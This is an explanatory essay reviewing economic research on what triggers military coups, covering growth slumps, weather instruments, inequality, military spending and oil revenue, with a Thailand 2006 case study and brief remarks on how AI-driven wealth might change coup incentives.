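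The Sahel coups may also have encouraged one another. About 65 per cent of coups since 1950 took place within five years of a coup in an adjacent country. But neighbours often share the same troubles, which could explain this pattern even if one coup did not cause the next. Gassebner and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Miller, Joseph and Ohl that measured the connections between countries in several ways and found no sign that coups spread across borders.

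These explanations are difficult to separate even in a single country. In Niger, the soldiers who fought in Niamey in August 2026 were challenging a military government that had taken power in a coup three years earlier. A coup trap could explain the fighting, but so could the poverty and insurgency that Niger already had before that coup.

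## Do economic slumps trigger coups?

Poverty changes too slowly to explain why a coup happens in one year and not the next, but a slump might. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 factors and found that slow growth in the previous year was one of the few consistently associated with more coups. It is harder to show that the slumps helped cause them.

### Why the raw figures mislead

Economic growth is usually weak around the time of a coup. In countries that have had coups since 1970, it averages 4.0 per cent in ordinary years, 2.7 per cent in the year before a coup and just over 1 per cent in the year of the coup, according to Aya and Tucker.

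These figures suggest that slumps trigger coups, but fear of a coup can also cause a slump. If business owners hear rumours of a plot, they may put off building a factory, and tourists may stay away. Growth then falls before the coup, even though the threat of the coup caused the fall. An incompetent ruler might also damage the economy and, separately, turn his officers against him.

Comparing growth and coups in the same year is even riskier, because the coup may damage the economy. In *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, Gerling (2017) studied 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. In the simplest analysis, each percentage point of lower growth was associated with a 0.8-point higher chance of a coup attempt that year. But if a coup cuts growth by 2.3 points in the same year, as Aya and Tucker estimate, that alone would produce a relationship nearly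 half as strong in Gerling's data, even if growth had no effect on coups.

Bad data can have the opposite effect and hide a real link. Most coups happen in poor countries, where GDP is hard to measure. If the statistics record some slumps that never happened and miss others that did, the recorded slump years will look too much like the other years. Kim (2014) compared four widely used sources for growth in income per head and found correlations between them of only 0.49 to 0.78, where 1 would mean they always moved together. Slower growth was associated with more coup attempts in all four sources, but the strength and precision of the link varied.

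### Letting the weather decide

Economists often deal with these problems by using an instrumental variable, something that changes growth but has no other connection with the outcome they want to explain. In poor farming countries, they often use rainfall. A dry year reduces harvests and lowers national income, and neither plotters nor nervous investors can affect the rain. Researchers set aside other reasons growth varies and test whether the outcome is more common when the weather has slowed the economy. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used this method on 41 African countries and found that a five-percentage-point drop in growth made civil conflict 50% more likely the following year.

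In its simplest form, the calculation is a division:

effect of growth on coups = (change in coup risk in dry years) / (change in growth in dry years)

Suppose economic growth is 2 percentage points lower in dry years, and coup attempts happen in 6 per cent of dry years and 5 per cent of other years. Each percentage point of growth lost to drought would then raise the risk of a coup attempt by half a percentage point.

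That answer is right only if drought affects coups solely through growth, a condition called the exclusion restriction. Suppose that 0.6 points of the extra risk came instead from protests over food prices that would have happened even if GDP had held up. The true effect of growth would be 0.4 / 2, or 0.2, and the method's estimate would be more than twice that. The error is larger when rain has less effect on growth. If dry years cut growth by only half a point, the same protests would add 1.2 to the estimate instead of 0.3.

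*Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* (Kim 2016) applied the method to coups, using changes in both rainfall and temperature. With all four measures of growth, a weather-related slowdown significantly raised the probability of a coup attempt. A one-standard-deviation drop in growth (6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the measure) raised the probability by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Coup attempts happen in roughly 5 per cent of country-years in samples of this kind, so a slump that size would about triple the risk. In estimates that did not use weather data, the same drop seemed to raise the risk by only 0.08 to 0.6 points.

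Bad GDP data, which Kim gives as one reason the two sets of estimates differ, probably can't explain most of the gap. If the errors in the four sources were unrelated, correlations of 0.49 to 0.78 would mean that at least half of the variation in a typical source was real. Noise would then shrink the estimated effect by about half at most, so correcting for it would raise 0.6 points to about 1.2, far below 9. The sources may share some errors, since they draw on many of the same national statistics, and noise could then be larger. But it would have to make up more than nine tenths of the variation in measured growth to close the gap.

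Kim's other explanation is that ordinary growth figures mix temporary slumps with lasting ones, and lasting slumps also reduce what a coup would win. Kim tested this using changes in oil prices, which have lasting effects on an exporting country's income. Growth caused by oil prices had little effect on coups, as the theory predicts. But oil money goes largely to the state, while a drought hits farmers and people who buy food. The difference between the oil and drought results might therefore depend on who loses the money rather than how long the loss lasts.

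### Do rulers pay for bad luck?

A slump could also endanger a ruler because people blame him for it. In *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, Galetovic and Sanhueza model an autocracy in which nobody can observe the ruler's policies directly, but bad policies tend to hurt the economy in the short run. In their model, coups are more likely in recessions, and the threat of a coup gives the ruler a reason to govern well. A higher average income could make coups either more or less likely, which fits the weak effect of income in their data.

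In the same data, a recession in the previous year raised the probability of a coup attempt by 47 per cent on average, so a risk of 5 per cent would rise to about 7.4 per cent. This gives rulers a fairly weak incentive to avoid bad policies. If such policies raised the chance of a recession from one in ten to three in ten, they would add less than half a percentage point to a ruler's yearly risk of facing a coup attempt. Because the recession came the year before, the coup attempt cannot have caused it, though fear of a coup could have.

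Burke (2011), in *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, finds that rulers are more likely to lose office after slumps they plainly did not cause, which suggests that people don't fully separate bad luck from bad government. The study covers 160 countries between 1963 and 2001 and uses four outside influences on growth as instruments: rainfall, temperature, the world prices of a country's commodity exports, and growth in the countries that buy its exports. Each extra percentage point of growth from these sources cut the chance that the leader would lose office the next year by 1.1 percentage points. Without the instruments, the estimate was 0.3. Burke suggests several reasons for the difference, including that leaders in trouble may press their statisticians to report better growth.

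Most of these leaders left office lawfully, for example by losing an election. Burke separately examines irregular exits, which include coups but also assassinations, popular revolts and rebel victories. An extra percentage point of growth reduced the probability of an irregular exit by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of about 3.6 per cent. This result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than most researchers prefer, and it doesn't separate coups from other irregular exits. The estimate also relies on only the 2.3 per cent of the variation in growth that the four influences together explain.

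Burke and Kim disagree about which kinds of shock matter. Burke found that export prices and trading partners' growth had significant effects on leaders' exits from office, while rainfall and temperature on their own did not. Kim found that weather had a strong effect and oil prices had almost none. The studies measure different things, because Burke's comparison of the four influences covers every kind of exit and leaves out failed coups. Still, the theory that only temporary shocks matter would be more convincing if both studies supported it.

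In Burke's data, rulers also purged opponents more often in years of slow growth, though this result is again significant only at the 10 per cent level. A purge might remove the officers most likely to plot, or it might frighten others into acting first. Gassebner and colleagues found that purges were associated with more coups, so purges may provoke more coups than they prevent.

### Studies that find less

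Several studies have found no link between growth and coups. Krishnarajan notes in an early draft of *Economic Growth and Coup Attempts* that work from the 1960s to the 1980s mostly found that coups follow downturns, while many later studies, with newer data and more refined methods, did not. Most of the later studies were about something else and included growth only as a control, so other variables may have absorbed its effect. But when Powell checked for this by dropping variables such as social instability, growth still made no significant difference.

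Krishnarajan's own explanation is that during the Cold War, a government backed by Washington or Moscow could survive a slump because its patron cared more about its loyalty than its growth rate. Once the superpowers withdrew, governments depended on domestic elites and citizens, who suffered when the economy shrank. Using data on 147 countries from 1962 to 2005, Krishnarajan finds that slow growth was associated with coup attempts after the Cold War, but during it only in more democratic countries.

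The argument is plausible, but it doesn't fit the research well. The older studies that linked downturns to coups could only have used data from the Cold War, when the link should have been weakest if the argument is right.

In their study of rainfall and democratic reform in sub-Saharan Africa, Brückner and Ciccone also tested whether low rainfall led to coups against democratic governments. It had almost no effect in the same year or the next. However, they counted only successful coups and had only 255 years of democracy to study across all countries, about a tenth of them with a coup.

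Brückner and Ciccone's result is very imprecise because it rests on so few cases. In their data, 10 per cent less rain lowers income by about 0.8 per cent. If rain affects coups only through income, their margin of error includes anything from an increase of almost 3 percentage points in the risk of a coup for each 1 per cent fall in income to a decrease of about the same size. Kim's estimate is an increase of roughly 1.4 points, well inside that range. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Kim's, and their data were too imprecise to detect an effect of that size.

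Commodity prices have been even less informative about coups in Africa. The economists Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman built an index of the export prices each country faces, and Gerling used the part covering oil, gas and minerals to isolate changes in growth. In those 39 countries, higher export prices were weakly associated with slightly slower growth, the reverse of what one would expect. The resulting estimate of how growth affects coup attempts is so imprecise that it is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

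### Lower incomes or hungry crowds?

The weather evidence depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that weather affects politics only through national income. Brückner and Ciccone mention two good reasons to doubt it. Heavy rain can flood roads and make it harder for opponents of a government to gather. In a drought, rural families may send their young men to the cities, where they are easier to mobilise.

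Gerling's study raises a more serious doubt, because it uses drought as an instrument for protest instead of growth, and finds that drought had no detectable effect on GDP growth. Droughts greatly increased the number of days of demonstrations, strikes and riots in densely populated areas, especially in West Africa, where Gerling estimates an increase of about 14 days a year. The likely reason is that city people depend on domestic harvests, and food prices rise when the harvest fails. Through these protests, a West African drought raised the chance of a coup attempt by about 5.5 percentage points, roughly doubling the average risk.

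Kim assumes that weather affects coups only through growth. Gerling assumes that, once growth is taken into account, drought affects coups only through urban protest. These assumptions can't both be right. Kim does find that part of the effect of growth runs through protest, which isn't a problem if slow growth causes the protests. But if drought causes protests by raising bread prices without reducing GDP, Kim's method would wrongly attribute the effect of food prices to growth.

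Gerling's measure of drought is crude, however, because it counts a country as being in drought whenever it gets less than about 459 millimetres of rain in a year. A normal year in the Sahel can therefore count as a drought, while a disastrously dry year in a wetter country does not. Brückner and Ciccone compared each country's rainfall with its own usual level and found that dry years did reduce income in much the same part of the world. Gerling may have missed this loss of income, through which drought could also lead to coups. Burke found no sign that the four outside influences on growth, taken together, changed the number of large protests worldwide.

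Gerling's instruments pass a standard validity test, but the test checks whether different instruments produce conflicting estimates, and most of Gerling's are the same drought measure applied to different regions. If drought also affects coups other than through economic slumps, the estimates could all be wrong in the same way, and the test might not detect it.

Rainfall is also hard to measure. The average African country in Brückner and Ciccone's study had 40 working rain gauges in the 1960s but only 8 after 2000. In data from gauges alone, a country's income appeared to affect its later rainfall, presumably because income affects how many gauges it keeps running. Brückner and Ciccone therefore used satellite data. With the gauge data, rainfall had no significant effect on income over the same period.

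Researchers must also decide what counts as a dry year. Miguel and colleagues used the year-to-year change in rainfall. If 150 centimetres of rain fall in a very wet year and 100 in the normal year that follows, that measure shows a drop of a third, even though there was no drought. Brückner and Ciccone preferred the level of rainfall. When they tried the year-to-year change instead, their results for democracy were positive, negative or insignificant depending on how they measured it. Ciccone (2011), in *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, went back to the data of Miguel and colleagues to work out why the two sides had reached different conclusions about rainfall and civil conflict.

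It is unclear whether bad weather leads to coups by lowering incomes, raising food prices or both. The officers' own opportunity cost seems the least likely route. Gerling argues that African elites depend less on the harvest than other people do, because they usually control the income from oil and minerals. A drought may hardly affect a colonel with a government salary, except through the protests it provokes.

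### How a crowd helps plotters

One reason the crowd might matter to a plotter is that protest helps plotters coordinate, according to a model by Casper and Tyson that Gerling summarises. Suppose two colonels would each join a coup if they thought its chance of success was at least 0.5. Each privately believes that the government is weak, but neither knows what the other thinks, so each puts the chance at 0.4 and does nothing. A secret report confirming the government's weakness might not change this, because each would still wonder whether the other had read it.

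A crowd in the capital that the police fail to clear is different, because both colonels see it and each knows that the other has seen it. If each now puts the chance of success at 0.6, both will join, although nobody has offered either of them anything new. Casper and Tyson find that protests have a stronger effect on coups where the press is freer, which makes sense if protests matter because everyone knows that they have happened. Peace Science Digest's *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups* summarises a study by Johnson and Thyne in which protests near the capital were more likely to lead to a coup than protests elsewhere, and non-violent protests were six times as effective as violent ones.

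Protest can also give insiders a reason to remove the ruler. They may fear that a revolution would oust them along with him, and remove him first to calm the protesters. Or they may hope that leading a popular cause will secure them a place under the next government.

Gerling did not find that protest makes coups more likely to succeed, although it should if it helps officers coordinate. In one of the two coup datasets, protest significantly raised the number of failed coups but not of successful ones. In the other, the estimate for failed coups was also larger, though neither estimate was significant. Gerling suggests that plotters may wrongly take a noisy crowd as a sign of a weak government, or expect support from protesters who dislike the army as much as they dislike the president. This could also help explain why the weather had no clear effect in Burke's study, because a drought that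 provoked only failed coups would not remove any leaders.

### Singh and Kim

These questions were the subject of a public disagreement in September 2014. At the end of August, Lesotho's prime minister fled to South Africa, saying that the army had overthrown him, and South African police then escorted him home. Writing for Good Authority, Singh used the episode to argue that public opinion has no influence on whether coups happen or succeed. The plotters he had interviewed in Ghana gave little thought to how civilians would react. Most assumed that the public would support them, and most coups were over before anyone could organise against them. In Mali, 64 per cent of people polled were satisfied with a successful coup even though a majority disliked military rule.

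Singh also used worldwide data on economic growth to test whether public opinion affects coups. People should be happier with their government when the economy is booming, so if public opinion mattered, coups should be rarer in good years. He found that growth made no difference to how often coups happened.

Kim replied on the same site eight days later with the weather results. Singh's reading of the raw data was reasonable, since Kim's own estimates were also close to zero without the instrument. But Kim argued that raw growth rates are too unreliable and too mixed to settle the matter, and that slumps lead to coups partly by causing protests. If so, public opinion does matter, at least when people express it in the streets. Kim added that treating protest as a signal fits well with Singh's view of coups as coordination problems.

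They could both be largely right. A protest can work as a signal without representing majority opinion, as long as it is large and visible enough for officers to know that their colleagues have noticed it. Plotters could exploit such a protest even if they cared as little about the public's wishes as Singh's Ghanaian officers did. Gerling's results on whether coups succeed are closer to Singh's view.

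### Preventing slumps or raising incomes

Nearly all the weather evidence comes from poor countries that depend on farming. Where agriculture was a smaller part of the economy, averaging 18 per cent of GDP, Brückner and Ciccone found no significant effect of rain on income or on democratic change. Rain hardly causes slumps in rich countries, so researchers can't use it to test whether slumps cause coups there. Burke's estimates for the richer half of countries also suggest that slow growth endangers leaders, but they are not statistically significant, and export prices and the weather explain little of those countries' growth.

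Within poor countries, there is stronger evidence that sudden falls in income lead to coup attempts than that a higher average income prevents them. That is a reason to protect people from sudden losses, for example with food reserves or payments that continue when government revenue falls. How much this would reduce the risk of a coup attempt depends on which estimate is right. Suppose a country has a 5 per cent risk in a normal year and a slump every fifth year. If a slump raises the risk by 47 per cent, preventing every slump would cut the average risk by only 9 per cent. If a slump adds 10 percentage points, as Kim's results imply for a bad one, preventing every slump would cut the average risk by 29 per cent.

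Based on the estimate by Baker and colleagues, doubling income would cut the risk of a coup by about a quarter, so it could do more good than preventing mild slumps. But that estimate may not be causal, and doubling income takes many years. Average income can also rise while many people suddenly lose income, as might happen if AI took their jobs, and none of these studies would count that as a slump.

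## Does it matter who receives the money?

A government can share wealth with the whole population or only with the insiders who could overthrow it. Social scientists have usually studied these options separately, asking either whether more equal societies have fewer seizures of power or whether governments can buy their soldiers' loyalty.

### Inequality and coups

Houle (2016), in *Why class inequality breeds coups but not civil wars*, studied 128 developing countries between 1960 and 2008. Inequality between social classes made coups more likely but had no discernible effect on civil wars. Houle argues that inequality causes conflict over who gets what, but that unequal countries also tend to do less coup-proofing, such as splitting the army into rival forces. An undivided army is better able both to defeat rebels and to overthrow the government.

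Other researchers have not found this link. Inequality failed both of Gassebner and colleagues' tests. Collier and Hoeffler found no effect of inequality on coup plots in Africa and later, in *Grand Extortion* (2006), no significant effect on successful coups worldwide. They did find that low income and slow growth both raised the risk of a successful coup. Their estimate for income, a 26 per cent lower risk for each doubling, is almost the same as Baker and colleagues'.

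Inequality, like income, may affect the risk of a coup through political unrest. If so, studies that adjust for unrest would understate its effect. Limited data may also explain some of the disagreement, since many poor countries rarely survey household incomes.

National figures may also miss the kind of inequality that matters to plotters. Suppose a country has two ethnic groups of equal size, and everyone in one earns 10 while everyone in the other earns 30. In a second country, half of each group earns 10 and half earns 30. Overall inequality is the same in both countries, but only the first has a poorer ethnic group, in which an officer shares a grievance with every other member. *Ethnic inequality and coups in sub-Saharan Africa* (Houle and Bodea, 2017) argues that large income gaps between ethnic groups raise the risk of a coup when incomes within each group are similar, because many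 plotters recruit from their own group.

### Inequality and elected leaders

The evidence on inequality is stronger for incumbent takeovers, at least the gradual kind that political scientists call democratic erosion. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) covers 92 countries between 1995 and 2020. It counts a democracy as eroding if its leader had weakened both the checks from voters and civil society and those from courts and legislatures. It finds 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

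The study measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. It used incomes after taxes and benefits, so the measure reflects government redistribution as well as wages. The model's estimated probability that a country's democracy is eroding in a given year is 4 per cent at Sweden's level of inequality (a Gini of 26.4), 8.4 per cent at the United States' level (38.4), and 31 per cent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. These estimates include erosion that began in earlier years, so they are higher than the chance that erosion starts in any one year.

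Average income mattered less than inequality. Income had no apparent effect when Rau and Stokes adjusted only for inequality. When they also adjusted for the year, richer countries seemed somewhat safer, though the result was only borderline significant. In that model, doubling income would cut the odds of democratic erosion by about 31 per cent. Lowering the Gini coefficient by about five points, less than half the gap between the United States and Sweden, would cut them by about as much.

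The adjustment for the year matters partly because Rau and Stokes did not correct their income figures for inflation. Countries therefore look richer in later years, when erosion was also more common, which could hide a protective effect of wealth. When Rau and Stokes compared each country with its own past, higher income and lower inequality were both significantly associated with less erosion. This is a reason not to dismiss wealth, even though equality was the more consistent predictor.

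The result for inequality holds with four sources of Gini data, with wealth instead of income, and when any one case of erosion is left out. The main weakness is the measure of erosion, which relies on experts' judgements. Little and Meng, whom Rau and Stokes cite, have questioned whether such judgements track real changes in democracy. The number of cases is also small. Schechtl (2025) still calls research on the subject inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries and looks at income rather than wealth. Rau and Stokes, however, also examine wealth and changes within countries.

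Democratic erosion could itself change inequality, but in some cases this would make the link between the two look weaker than it is. Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador both weakened democratic checks, and incomes became more equal while they governed.

Rau and Stokes left out democracies that fell to coups, so their findings can't settle the argument about coups. Inequality probably also affects coups differently from the way it affects the erosion of democracy by elected leaders. A leader who erodes democracy first has to win an election, and Rau and Stokes suggest that people who feel left behind are more willing to support someone who attacks courts and legislatures. Inequality is also associated with political polarisation, which makes voters readier to excuse their own side. Sharing wealth might therefore reduce support for such a leader without giving military officers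 any new reason to refuse an order to take part in a coup.

### Buying the army's loyalty

The obvious way to influence the colonel is to pay him. It is hard to tell from raw figures whether this works, because rulers who fear a coup have the most reason to pay. Suppose a secure government faces a 2 per cent annual risk of a coup and gives its army nothing extra, while an insecure one cuts its annual risk from 15 to 8 per cent by raising military pay. A researcher who compared the two would find four times as many coups in the country that paid more, even though the higher pay had nearly halved its risk.

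*Coups d'état and defense spending* (Bove and Nisticò, 2014) found that successful coups also led to large increases in the share of national income going to the military. It compared 40 countries that had coups with "synthetic" versions of them, each a blend of other countries chosen to match the real one before its coup. Since a recent coup is a sign that another may follow, this effect too could make generous military spending appear to raise the risk of a coup.

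The economist Gabriel Leon tried to remove this problem by comparing successful coups with failed ones, as Meyersson did, to estimate how coups affect military budgets. He then allowed for that effect when estimating how budgets affect coups. According to Econlib (2016), an economics website, his data covered 153 countries between 1963 and 1999. An increase of one standard deviation in military spending as a share of GDP cut the probability of a coup over five years from 18 per cent to 8 per cent, equivalent to a fall from about 4 per cent a year to under 2. Income had no effect once Leon compared each country with itself over time.

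In Collier and Hoeffler's model, officers can extort more spending from the government by threatening to make a coup more likely, but the threat exposes them to a purge. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to the government and the officers can double the risk of a coup. If the risk is normally 1 per cent, refusing them raises the government's expected loss by 1, so it will pay them at most 1 more. If the risk is normally 10 per cent, it will pay up to 10 more. Officers who expect to lose 3 from a purge will therefore make the threat only where the risk is normally 10 per cent.

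When the risk of a coup is too low for extortion, the model implies that governments should respond to a rise in risk by cutting military spending, because a bigger army contains more officers who might try to seize power. Collier and Hoeffler found roughly this pattern. Governments responded to a higher risk by cutting military spending when the risk was below about 9 per cent a year, and by increasing spending when it was above that. African governments, which faced much higher risks on average, tended to increase spending.

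Higher military spending seemed to reduce successful coups in Africa but not in the global data. Its effect on plots and attempts in Africa was weaker. Collier and Hoeffler's instruments for military spending included neighbouring countries' military spending. But a neighbour's build-up could also affect the risk of a coup by making officers think their own government was weak, so the method may not isolate the effect of spending.

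Eight months earlier, in *Coup Traps*, Collier and Hoeffler (2005) had used the same records of African coups and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that high military spending might even raise the risk. Since the same two economists drew both conclusions from much the same events, neither conclusion deserves much confidence. Collier and Hoeffler also acknowledge that extra spending may pay for rival forces that watch each other, in which case fewer coups would not show that the money had bought anyone's loyalty.

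Rulers seem to treat a well-funded army as less of a threat. In *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, Powell (2014) examined whether leaders who fear their own soldiers distract them by threatening other countries. Powell expected autocrats to have less reason to do this when their armies had more money, and global data from 1962 to 2000 strongly supported this. But this is evidence about what rulers fear, and they may be wrong about what makes their officers loyal.

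A larger military budget may not make any officer better off, since the money could go on fighter jets or on recruiting 10,000 more privates. Sabate argues that total military spending hides such differences and finds no relationship between the total and how often coups happen, so it makes more sense to look separately at payments to officers. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), who collected data on officers' salaries in the Middle East and North Africa, argue that senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different incentives and opportunities. A measure that keeps senior officers loyal may therefore not work on lower-ranking ones.

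### Paying an army not to take over

A government that depends on its army for survival may have to pay it well indefinitely. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2007) models a country where a rich elite holds power and most citizens are poor. Democracy would make the elite pay for public services, so the elite may build an army to prevent it. But an army strong enough to repress the citizens could also overthrow the elite and rule in its place.

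The elite in this model has three choices. If inequality is low, or the army is unlikely to succeed, it does best to allow democracy, since voters won't demand much. If inequality is high and the army is effective, it usually does best to repress the citizens and pay soldiers enough to keep them loyal. Sometimes it prefers to repress the citizens but pay soldiers less, and accepts the risk that the army will take over.

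Suppose each soldier would receive 100 a year under a military dictatorship, a coup has a 0.5 chance of success, and a failed coup leaves him with nothing. If he values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, a lasting dictatorship is worth 1,000 to him and an attempted coup is worth 500. A permanent wage of 50 a year is also worth 500, so it is just enough to keep him loyal.

A new democracy that inherits this army faces a harder problem, because soldiers know that voters will shrink the army as soon as it is safe to do so. If a soldier expects to be out of the army next year and living on 20 a year, that future income is worth only 180 to him now. The government would have to pay him 320 this year to match the value of a coup. A promise of 50 a year for ever would be enough if he believed it, but he would not. If the government can afford only 200 this year, it can't prevent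 the coup.

An officer who expected AI systems to replace him would have a similar reason to distrust a promise of lasting pay. So the size of a share of AI wealth may matter less than whether its recipients think they can keep it after they are no longer needed.

In this model, inequality causes coups in two ways. It gives the elite a reason to build a repressive army in the first place, and it makes the army harder for a later democracy to control. A country that shared its wealth before building such an army could avoid both problems. Sharing it afterwards helps less, partly because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that soldiers don't benefit from public services. That assumption seems too strict, since an officer's children may attend a state school and his parents may use a state hospital.

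### Oil on land and oil at sea

Oil revenue usually reaches the state before anyone else, so we can use it to study what happens when a government suddenly has more to share or to steal. Most earlier studies found no link between oil and coups. In *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?*, Nordvik (2019) found that higher oil prices made coups more likely in countries that produce oil mostly onshore and less likely in those that produce it mostly offshore. The earlier version of the study, Nordvik (2014), covers 172 countries from 1900 to 2012.

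Combining the two groups could hide both effects. If a price rise lifts the annual coup risk from 4 to 6 per cent in one country and cuts it from 4 to 2 per cent in another, the average stays at 4 per cent. This might help explain why Kim found that growth caused by oil prices had little effect on coups.

Nordvik suggests that armies explain the difference between onshore and offshore oil. Rebels can attack wells and pipelines on land, so when oil becomes more valuable, a government has more reason to build up its army to protect them. The larger army may then turn on the government. A platform far out at sea is much harder for rebels to capture, so the government doesn't need as many soldiers and can spend the oil money on keeping supporters happy. Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2022), in *Oil price shocks and conflict escalation*, found a similar difference for civil conflict.

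This comparison is useful because governments don't choose whether their oil lies under land or sea. But governments and companies decide where to look for oil and when to drill, and offshore fields usually need more capital and expertise. Countries that rely on offshore oil may therefore differ from onshore producers in other ways. Norway's oil is offshore, which might help explain its stability, along with its wealth and institutions.

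Other work suggests that resource wealth helps rulers more generally. Brausmann and Grieg found that discoveries of giant oil and gas fields reduced an autocrat's risk of losing power. In their model, the ruler spends some of the new wealth on weapons, which makes a coup less likely to succeed and leads opponents to wait longer to attempt one. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, though, resource income makes coups against democracies more likely because soldiers could seize it for themselves. Its effect on coups against a ruling elite is ambiguous because the elite can also use the income to pay soldiers.

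Much foreign aid, like oil revenue, passes through the government. Collier and Hoeffler estimate that raising aid from 5.4 per cent of national income, the average in their data, to 9.9 per cent, the African average, increases the risk of a successful coup by 37 per cent. Because instability may itself lead donors to cut or increase aid, they relied on differences in aid caused by how much the largest donors gave overall and how close each recipient was to them geographically, culturally and politically. But closeness to a powerful donor might affect coups in ways other than through aid, especially during the Cold War.

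If the estimate is right, countries that lead in AI could make coups more likely elsewhere by sharing their gains through foreign governments. Paying households directly would leave less in the treasury for plotters to capture, although a new ruler might be able to redirect the payments.

### A ruler caught between two groups

A ruler with limited money may have to choose between paying the elite and keeping the public content. *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies* (Dorsch and Maarek, 2015) models this choice in an autocracy. The ruler gives the elite advantages, such as protection from competition, so that they don't stage a coup. These advantages damage the economy, which makes a popular revolt more likely.

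Some rulers in the model can enrich the elite at less cost to the public than others can. Citizens can't see which kind they have, so they judge by how the economy is doing. Suppose half of all possible rulers are good, and a bad year happens 20 per cent of the time under a good ruler and 60 per cent of the time under a bad one. After a bad year, citizens put the chance that their ruler is good at

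(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

If citizens revolt whenever their estimate of that chance falls below 0.4, the elite risks losing everything. To prevent this, the elite can itself remove the ruler. Citizens know nothing about the replacement, so their estimate returns to 0.5, they don't revolt, and the elite keeps its advantages.

Dorsch and Maarek cite the coups in Egypt in 2013 and Burkina Faso in 2014, which both followed huge protests and calmed them for a while. They also found, using an instrumental variable for unrest, that unrest made coups more likely in sub-Saharan Africa. By this account, making ordinary people better off can prevent coups even if it does nothing for the officers, because the elite no longer needs to remove the ruler to calm the public.

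But the source of the money matters. If the ruler funds broad sharing by taking away the elite's advantages, he makes a revolt less likely and a coup more likely. Fast growth could let him satisfy both the public and the elite, provided the elite didn't also demand more to stay loyal. In the model, each member of the elite has an equal chance of becoming ruler after a coup. If there are ten of them and the office is worth 200, that chance is worth 20 to each. If AI wealth makes the office worth 2,000, the chance is worth 200, and the ruler has to offer much more to keep them loyal.

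*IMF Programs and the Risk of a Coup d'état* (Casper 2017) describes what may happen when a ruler can no longer pay his allies. State companies, public spending and banks are common sources of favours for those allies, and the IMF often lends on condition that a government sells the companies, cuts the spending and reforms the banks. When the ruler begins to carry out a programme, his allies learn that future favours will be smaller, and those who stand to lose have a reason to act before the money runs out. Because the news is public, it may also help them coordinate, as a protest can.

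Governments usually turn to the IMF in an economic crisis, and the crisis could provoke a coup even if the loan's conditions did not. Cebotari and colleagues, who work for the IMF, are more optimistic about its role. They conclude that better economic policy does more to prevent political breakdown in fragile countries than elsewhere, and that outside lenders should therefore stay involved. Both arguments could hold if reform is dangerous at first and helpful later, but a ruler could be overthrown before it helps.

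Broad spending can also fail to prevent coups because it reaches the wrong people. *Rethinking Coup Risk* (2018) uses data from 44 sub-Saharan countries from 1960 to 2000 to test the old idea that rulers stay in power by keeping city dwellers happy, for example with cheap food. It finds that governments that favoured established rural elites faced a lower risk of coups, and argues that concentrating on urban consumers made regimes more vulnerable. Cheap food in the cities often means low prices for farmers, so the study doesn't test the effect of sharing gains with everyone.

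Sharing the gains a little more widely might even be worse than not sharing them at all. *Coups* (2025) uses selectorate theory, which starts from the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler who needs very few can reward each of them lavishly, and one who needs a large part of the population has to provide good public services. Supporters benefit least at some small or intermediate number, which is where the theory predicts coups.

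### Thailand in 2006

Thailand is the best-known case in which redistribution to the poor may have provoked a coup. Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecoms billionaire elected in 2001, introduced health care at 30 baht (less than a dollar) a visit and a loan fund for every village. Poor rural voters helped him win a landslide in 2005. The army overthrew him in September 2006. The economy was growing by about 5 per cent that year, so a slump can't explain the coup.

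On one reading, Bangkok's middle class and old elite supported a coup to stop paying for benefits that went mainly to the countryside. That is the motive in Acemoglu and Robinson's coup condition. *Policy Change and Coups* (2015) argues more broadly that major policy changes in unequal societies lead the part of the elite that loses out to attempt coups, and finds that the risk of a coup rises considerably in such periods.

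The aftermath doesn't fit this reading well. The government that the army installed kept the health scheme and abolished its 30-baht fee, while the military's budget rose sharply. In *Economic Origins of Democratic Breakdown?*, Slater, Smith and Nair also found that across Southeast Asia, successful redistribution did not inspire authoritarian takeovers and the new rulers did not reverse it. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman traced fewer than a third of the democratic breakdowns they examined to conflict between the elite and the masses, and noted that some who overthrew democracies promised more redistribution.

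A second reading is that the army was protecting itself. Thaksin had promoted relatives and allies within it, including a cousin who became army chief. Acemoglu and colleagues write that the Thai military has intervened repeatedly since 1932, whenever civilian institutions threatened its power. A third reading is that the coup grew out of political deadlock. Thaksin's family sold its telecoms company in early 2006 without paying tax on the profit, and large protests followed. The opposition boycotted an election, and a court annulled the result.

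Redistribution may still have mattered, but more because it won votes than because it cost money. Thaksin's opponents kept the health scheme, which showed they could afford it, but they could not beat him at an election. The army seized power again in 2014, two weeks after a court removed his sister as prime minister. If the votes mattered more than the cost, a benefit that voters associate with one leader is more likely to provoke a coup than one that every party supports and no leader can take credit for.

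### Separating sharing from wealth

None of these studies separates the effect of broad sharing on coups from that of high average income. Rau and Stokes come closest, because they compare countries at the same income and each country with its own past, but they study democratic erosion rather than coups. They also measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which can fall for many reasons, such as higher factory wages, heavier taxes on the rich, or a new dividend for everyone. These changes may have different political effects.

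The most relevant evidence on coups is Slater and colleagues' finding that more redistributive taxation went with fewer coups in 139 countries between 1972 and 2007. This counts against the fear that redistribution usually provokes coups. It is weaker evidence that redistribution prevents them, because Slater and colleagues blame democratic breakdown on weak states, and a government strong enough to tax its richest citizens can probably also control its generals.

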